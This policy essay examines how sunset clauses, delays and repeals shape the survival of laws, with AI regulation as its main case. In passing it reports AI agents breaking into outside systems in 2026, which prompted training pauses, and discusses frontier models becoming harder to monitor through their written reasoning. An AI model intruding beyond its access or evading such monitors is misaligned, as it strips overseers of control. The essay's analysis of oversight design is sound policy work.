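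Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell avoided some of these problems by studying programmes instead of agencies. In "After Enactment" (2010), they followed federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003 and found that many ended. A programme was more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted since the Congress that created it. Lewis also found that agencies were more likely to end after political turnover. In later work, he found that agencies insulated from the president's control lasted longer. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the new under secretary, who would have little such insulation.

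These studies make it hard to believe that a new AI office will last just because it is a public body. But they measure only whether bodies survived, so they cannot show how many of the survivors were still useful.

### How an expiry date reverses the default

A sunset clause makes a law or power expire on a set date unless someone renews it. Supporters then have to assemble a majority to keep the law, whereas a law without a sunset clause stays in force until its opponents assemble a majority to repeal it. Jacob Gersen analysed this reversal in "Temporary Legislation" (2007).

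Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70% chance of wanting to keep an audit rule, independently of one another. Without an expiry date, the rule disappears only if all three want to remove it. The chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, so the rule has about a 97% chance of surviving. With an expiry date, it survives only if all three want to keep it, and its chance falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Real politicians bargain and follow their parties, so the difference is usually smaller.

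Gersen thought temporary laws especially suitable for newly recognised risks. Legislators know little when they first act, and an expiry date makes a later, better-informed legislature decide again. A review clause is weaker because it obliges officials to reconsider a rule, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing.

The reversal also depends on who can renew the measure. The emergency over Iran is set to expire every year, but the president alone can extend it by publishing a notice, so the expiry date has done little to end it.

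A measure that needs repeated renewal has a substantial risk of expiring eventually, even if each renewal is likely. If it has a 90% chance of renewal each time, it has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of surviving five renewals. A law that must be renewed every three years would reach its fifth renewal after 15 years.

| Chance of each renewal | Survives one renewal | Survives five | Survives ten |
|---|---|---|---|
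| **98%** | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| **90%** | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| **70%** | 70% | 17% | 3% |

A long record of renewals is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it looks, because the laws least likely to be renewed drop out early. Suppose half of all temporary laws have a 98% chance of being renewed each time, and the other half have a 70% chance. The average chance at the first renewal is 84%. After five renewals, most of the weaker laws have gone, and the average for those that remain is 94%. That increase could be mistaken for renewal becoming a habit, even though no individual law has become harder to end.

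### The Patriot Act

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent and gave the other two new expiry dates.

One of those two was Section 215, which let investigators obtain business records. The National Security Agency (NSA) used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress had renewed the section repeatedly before Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. At the next deadline, in June 2015, the power lapsed briefly, and the law that restored it ended the government's bulk collection. The expiry date was useful here because critics had new information and supporters needed their votes to renew the power.

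Section 215 lapsed again in March 2020. The House and Senate passed different renewal bills, President Trump threatened a veto, and Congress never agreed on a final text. The law went back to an older, narrower version that covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car hire. Investigators could still use the expired power in cases that had begun earlier. The NSA had already abandoned the smaller phone-records programme that replaced bulk collection under Section 215. A federal privacy board reported in 2020 that this smaller programme had cost about $100 million and had produced unique information only twice.

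Of the sixteen provisions, Congress narrowed or let lapse the two that kept their expiry dates. The dates may not have caused this, because these were among the most disputed powers to begin with. But the dates did force votes that critics would otherwise have struggled to get.

### Section 702 surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The renewals have both restricted and expanded the power. In 2024, for instance, Congress limited the FBI's searches for information about Americans but widened the range of companies that must cooperate.

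The 2024 law lasted two years, and a further extension ran until 12 June 2026. A week before that deadline, seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block another extension in a procedural vote (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). The House then rejected a short-term extension on 11 June and left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). That made a lapse almost certain. It would be the first in the programme's history, according to *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

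The immediate obstacle to extending Section 702 was a dispute over an appointment, which had little to do with whether the surveillance worked. Democrats opposed an extension after Trump chose Bill Pulte to oversee the intelligence agencies, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). Officials regard the power as vital, and by the government's count, over three-fifths of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it, according to McDaniel's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

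The surveillance could also continue after the statute expired. McDaniel explained that a court authorises the collection once a year, and the law lets it continue until the current authorisation runs out. Companies would still have to hand over data, though some lawmakers feared that they would go to court and stop cooperating in the meantime. A researcher who recorded only the statute's expiry date would therefore date the end of the surveillance too early.

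### Texas's reviews

Under a 1977 Texas law, most state agencies expire on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another twelve years. A commission made up mainly of legislators first reviews each agency. Its permanent staff ask whether the state still needs the agency's work and whether another body could do it, and the commission holds public hearings before it makes recommendations.

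The Texas legislature has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred the work of about 50 more. It has kept most of the agencies reviewed, often changing their powers or management. This suggests that the reviews matter more as regular chances to reform agencies than as a way to abolish them. It is hard to know how many of these changes the legislature would have made without the reviews.

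Politicians can also use the deadlines as leverage in unrelated disputes. In 2017 the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, held up a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board and four other agencies. He did this to force a special session on which toilets transgender people could use, though nobody in the dispute seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. The session took place and the agencies survived, but the toilet bill failed.

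About 35 other states adopted sunset laws in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and many later suspended or repealed them. Reviews take staff and legislators' time, and few of these states closed enough agencies to satisfy people who had hoped for smaller government. A state that reviewed its AI office every few years would need experts who did not depend on that office for information.

### Time limits in two federal AI bills

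The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The draft's duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed verifiers would also end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. So would the statutory basis of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Protection for whistleblowers would have no expiry date.

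The FRONTIER Act followed in July as a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It has no general expiry date.

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety frameworks and incident reports** | Expire after three years | No expiry |
| **Independent verification** | Expires after three years | No expiry |
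| **Federal AI office** | Expires after three years | No expiry |
| **Limits on state AI laws** | Expire after three years | No expiry, but narrower |
| **Whistleblower protection** | No expiry | Not included |
| **Emergency orders** | Not included | Lapse after 45 or 90 days |

Three years would have given Congress little evidence. If the draft had become law on 1 July 2027, the largest developers would have had until July 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire verifiers, and both duties would have ended in July 2030. The centre's report to Congress in January 2029 could have covered only six months of experience with the frameworks, and its January 2030 report only eighteen months. Congress would have needed to start work on a renewal soon after the first report.

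Under the draft, if Congress did nothing, the federal duties and the bar on state laws would both end, and New York and California could enforce their own rules again. Developers that prefer one federal rule would therefore have a reason to support renewal. But each part has its own sunset clause, so Congress could renew the bar on state laws and let the duties lapse, which would leave developers with fewer obligations than before the act.

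The FRONTIER Act would permit delays at the start instead. Its verification duty would begin no earlier than a year after the government licensed the first verifier able to take on a client. If licensing took two years, a three-year law would expire as the first verifiers were starting work. That is a reasonable argument for dropping the June draft's dates, but not for having no expiry date, because a law could count its term from when verification begins.

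The bill does put time limits on its strongest power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final order after at most 90. The secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only after a new written finding based on "the facts as they exist at the time of renewal", according to the U.S. House of Representatives text. Suspending a model for a full year would take a final order and at least three renewals.

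These renewals would be harder to treat as a formality than the yearly notices about Iran. The secretary would have to publish each one, with redactions if necessary, and send it to Congress within three days. The developer could challenge it in court. According to the summary from Lori Trahan's office, the secretary would also have to lift an order early once the risk had passed. But the bill does not limit the number of renewals or require a vote of Congress, so a secretary who feared blame could keep finding that the risk was still imminent.

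Congress may still change these terms. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take up the bill in September. After the Hugging Face intrusion, he also wanted to add language on containing models, but his proposal did not address how long the act would last. The House Science Committee approved a separate bill for another part of the June draft, which would put the AI standards centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). When legislators split up a package like this, they can easily leave out its expiry dates.

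### The case against expiry dates

An expiry date can remove a protection that almost everyone wants. Since 2007, federal officials had inspected chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme. Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote in the Senate, and the deadline passed without one. Inspectors lost their authority over more than 3,000 high-risk sites.

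AI rules would face the same danger, since Congress often misses deadlines. Part of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015, which the June draft would renew, lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. A grace period would help. Texas normally gives an agency a year to wind up its work, and an AI law could similarly keep incident reporting in force for a year after the deadline while legislators finished a replacement.

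Sunset clauses also invite repeated lobbying. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Rebecca Kysar argued in "The Sun Also Rises" (2006) that expiring tax provisions help politicians collect contributions from the companies that depend on them. An AI law that expired every three years would give developers and verifiers a reason to pay lobbyists before each renewal. The public would also have to follow each renewal debate, which it does less well than an organised industry.

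Uncertainty about whether a law will be renewed may discourage investment in compliance. Suppose a law expires every three years unless renewed, and a verifier can build a testing laboratory for 10 million and earn 3 million a year from it while the law lasts. At a discount rate of 10%, three years of income are worth 7.5 million today, so the verifier will not build the laboratory if it expects the law to expire. If it expects a 90% chance of renewal each time, the expected income is worth about 23 million. With these numbers, the laboratory is worth building if the chance of renewal is above about a third.

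The objection therefore applies mainly to laws that people expect to expire. An expiry date can also keep switching costs low, because a company that avoids expensive, specialised equipment has less to lose when the rule changes. But if companies meet a three-year duty with temporary staff and paperwork, Congress may judge the rule by a version that nobody seriously tried to make work.

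## Controls that are delayed, withdrawn or put to other uses

The opposite danger to entrenchment is dropping a control before it has had time to work. Competition could cause this, because a company that accepts a costly control on its own may lose customers to a rival that does not.

Suppose two AI developers are each deciding whether to hold back a new model for six months of safety work. Each earns 10 if both wait and 7 if neither does. If only one waits, it earns 4 and its rival earns 14. Each developer earns more by skipping the work whatever the other does (14 against 10, or 7 against 4), so both skip it and earn 7 instead of 10. A law that made both wait would leave both better off. States that compete for investment face a similar choice. Promises by a single company or state should therefore weaken sooner than rules that bind every competitor.

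### Four kinds of gradual change

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen (2010), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish four ways in which rules change after people adopt them.

- **Displacement:** new rules replace the old ones, suddenly or slowly.
- **Layering:** new rules join old ones that stay in place. For example, a school system that adds vouchers may gradually stop working as a system of neighbourhood schools.
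- **Drift:** the text stays the same while the world changes. Japan's ruling party kept its advantage partly by not moving parliamentary seats to the cities as voters moved there.
- **Conversion:** people use an existing rule for a new purpose. A Socialist government in France passed laws in the early 1980s to strengthen trade unions, and employers used ambiguities in them to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions.

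Mahoney and Thelen predict which kind of change will occur based on whether a rule's defenders can block change and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule.

| | Little freedom to interpret | Much freedom to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change** | Layering. Opponents cannot remove the rule, so they add to it. | Drift. Opponents let the rule fall out of date. |
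| **Defenders cannot block change** | Displacement. Opponents replace the rule. | Conversion. People keep the rule and redirect it. |

The prediction for drift looks doubtful, because a compute threshold leaves officials almost nothing to interpret and still drifts as training becomes more efficient. The number of seats in a Japanese electoral district was just as exact, and it drifted too. Drift seems to require only changing circumstances and enough vetoes to block an update. The other three predictions fit the AI controls that changed in 2025 and 2026 better, with one exception.

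### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

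Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and more powerful models were available by the time a longer laboratory study finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

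The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company also sets itself public but non-binding goals and publishes a risk report every three to six months. Nobody outside Anthropic could veto the change, so Mahoney and Thelen would predict displacement. State laws would not have prevented the change either, because each company writes its own safety framework.

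Anthropic kept the safeguards already running but changed its commitments for higher levels of protection before its models had reached those levels. In May 2025 it activated its third level, which includes filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it has continued to improve those filters.

Despite competition, Anthropic and OpenAI still paused training in the summer and autumn of 2026 after their agents had broken into outside systems. But without the old promise, outsiders had no agreed condition for judging whether a pause was due or had ended too soon.

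### The EU's delay

The EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment agents, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus package. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

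The legislators' main reasons for the delay were practical. European bodies had not finished the technical standards, member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and compliance was costing more than expected. The legislators also mentioned competitiveness, but a delay would have been tempting even without foreign rivals, because companies cannot easily comply before the standards exist.

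Parliament and the Council both had to agree, and the result was closer to adding new rules on top of the old ones than to repealing them. They kept the high-risk duties and added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. They also weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Companies must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

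The delay will have effects after December 2027. A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can generally keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The later date gives companies sixteen more months to start selling stand-alone systems on those terms. Developers of agents should benefit less than makers of simpler products, because agents change often.

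### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed one of the first broad state AI laws in May 2024. It required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and was due to take effect in February 2026. Polis joined the calls to change the law as soon as he had signed it, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Legislators twice failed to rewrite it. The second time, in a special session, they agreed only to delay it until 30 June 2026.

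In October 2025 Polis set up a working group, and the legislature adopted its proposal almost word for word the following spring. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, 47 days before the original law would have taken effect. The new law drops the duty of care and many of the requirements for managing AI within a company. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it keeps duties of transparency and documentation, and rights for consumers when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them. These provisions take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays them.

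Critics had complained about the law's broad scope, its burden on Colorado businesses and uncertainty over how to comply, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. The complaint about the burden on businesses fits the idea that states weaken rules to compete for business. The complaints about scope and uncertainty would have been good reasons to rewrite the law even if no company could leave the state. Colorado also faced federal pressure. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* mentions an executive order by President Trump challenging state AI laws. It also mentions that the state attorney general decided not to enforce the original law while its replacement was pending.

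Colorado's law is the exception to Mahoney and Thelen's predictions. Its "reasonable care" standard leaves much open to interpretation, so their theory would predict drift or conversion. But nobody could reinterpret the law through enforcement because it had not yet taken effect, and the legislature could replace it once the working group had found terms that both parties would support.

### New remits for the safety institutes

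The British and American governments set up AI safety institutes in 2023 without passing laws to define their work, so both governments could redirect them without a vote. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. That June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute and described it as a service to industry that would test for national security risks, examine foreign AI systems and guard against burdensome regulation abroad.

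The American body has since changed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

Both institutes are good examples of conversion, since officials had wide freedom to interpret their tasks and few people could stop them. The work on bias was lost, but the technical testing has continued and grown. The British institute has tested advanced models since November 2023, before and after its change of name. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help companies develop safety practices that could later inform formal standards, and says the institute is not seeking to make them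 mandatory.

### Whether rules are easier to drop before companies comply

A company that has already paid a rule's set-up costs has less to gain from repeal, which is one way an opponent of a rule can come to defend it. If this effect is strong, most of the controls that legislatures and companies withdraw will be ones that are not yet operating.

| Control | Operating when the change came? | Result |
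|---|---|---|
| **Colorado's duty of care** | No | Repealed |
| **EU high-risk duties** | No | Postponed |
| **Anthropic's commitments for higher safety levels** | No | Replaced by recommendations and non-binding goals |
| **Anthropic's third level of safeguards** | Yes | Kept |
| **EU bans and duties for general-purpose models** | Yes | Kept, with new bans |
| **EU duty on staff understanding of AI** | Yes, since February 2025 | Weakened |

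The first five cases fit. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the EU did not suspend or defer duties that already applied. The sixth case does not fit, but companies had less invested in that duty than in a testing laboratory, because training courses need little lasting equipment. The 2023 US executive order is another exception, because Trump revoked it after companies had begun reporting to the government.

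The pattern also has other explanations. The duties that had not begun were among the most demanding, and some lacked standards, so they might have been delayed first even if every company had already prepared. Whether a duty has begun is also a poor measure of whether companies have spent money on it, because a careful company would have spent much of its money well before August 2026. A better test would be whether, under the same rule, companies that had prepared early lobbied less for the delay than those that had not. Some early preparers might even have opposed the delay, since it removed their head start.

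Delays may also make further delays more likely. Suppose preparing for a rule costs a company 4 million, and being unprepared on the start date costs it 6 million in fines and lost sales. Suppose also that after any delay, legislators will rewrite the rule so much that early work is wasted. The company should then prepare only if it thinks the chance of a delay is below one third, since (1 − 1/3) × 6 = 4. After watching Colorado and the EU, it may put the chance at 40% and wait. If most companies do the same, the industry will be unprepared at the next deadline, which gives legislators a reason to delay again. This is only a conjecture, but it can be checked against what happens at the EU's next start date, in December 2027.

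### A rule that relies on visible reasoning

Controls can also weaken because the technology they apply to changes. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that overseers are losing some of their ability to supervise frontier models by reading the reasoning those models write out.

A law might require companies to scan this reasoning and report anything suspicious. If agents attempt 100 harmful actions a year and the scan goes from catching 80% of them to 40%, officials receive 40 reports a year instead of 80. Every company still complies, and the drop looks like progress. This kind of drift is harder to notice than an outdated threshold because nobody knows how many cases the scan missed.

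Legislators could avoid this by requiring a result instead of a method. For example, they could require a company's monitors to catch most of a set of planted harmful actions, as in Anthropic's test of approval prompts, and let the company choose how. Alternatively, the law could make developers keep their models open to scrutiny. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability must not make models harder to scrutinize. Such a rule would preserve the old method of oversight, but a developer that obeyed it might have to give up a more capable design, and the pressure from rivals would return.

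### When records of agents become records of people

Logs of what agents do also contain information about the people who supervise or use them. When a clerk approves an agent's payment, the log may show who approved it, when, and how many seconds they took. An agent's identity code can lead back to the customer it shops for. An employer could use the approval logs to rank its clerks, and a retailer could use the identity codes to profile its customers, even if engineers designed both to catch faulty agents.

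In February 2026, Anthropic published a goal of keeping central records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". The company said from the start that it would monitor both staff and AI, and an employee who stole a model could do great harm, so this is not strictly a case of converting a control to a new use. A company could also use such records to find staff who had spoken to journalists, but that possibility is speculative, and Anthropic's plan is not evidence of it.

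Older monitoring systems provide firmer evidence. Since December 2017, most long-distance lorry drivers in the United States have had to log their driving hours with electronic devices, a requirement meant to reduce fatigue. The sociologist Karen Levy describes in *Data Driven* (2022) how trucking companies combined these devices with their own software to manage drivers' performance. Congress had allowed the government to use the logs only to enforce safety and related rules, but that limit did not apply to employers. Regulators did forbid companies to use the devices to harass drivers, after a court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 2011 because they had not dealt with harassment.

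Legal limits can also fail when the data are easy to obtain. Singapore's police could lawfully use contact-tracing records, but German law prohibited this. Yet in late 2021, police in Mainz who were looking for witnesses to a man's fatal fall obtained the details of 21 people from Luca, an app that logged restaurant visits. Prosecutors later apologised. More encouragingly, Germany's parliament barred the police from using lorry-toll records, and kept the ban when politicians asked for access to investigate serious crimes.

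The EU's 2026 amendments contain stricter safeguards that legislators could adapt for agents' logs. These safeguards cover sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, that companies process to detect bias in an AI system. A company must put technical limits on re-use, control and document access, and pass the data to nobody else. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. For the logs of high-risk systems, the AI Act sets a minimum retention period of six months but no maximum, though general data protection law still forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need or to use it for purposes incompatible with the original one.

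Deleting logs early makes it harder to investigate problems that are discovered late. An investigator who discovers in the eighth month that an agent has been sending payments to the wrong account will want the logs from the first month. To reduce the conflict between investigators' needs and clerks' privacy, a bank could keep the record of the agent's actions for years but encrypt the clerks' names after a few weeks. Investigators could recover a name by giving a written reason, but managers could not recover names for performance reviews.

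These limits matter for entrenchment because each new use of a system can give more people a reason to keep it. Mahoney and Thelen cite German trade unions, which opposed company-based training in the late nineteenth century but came to support it once many of their members had qualified through it. Similarly, an employer that uses agents' logs to rate its clerks may want to keep the logging rule even after better software has made the logs useless for catching faulty agents. If the law had barred that use from the start, the employer would lose nothing when the rule ended and would save on storage.
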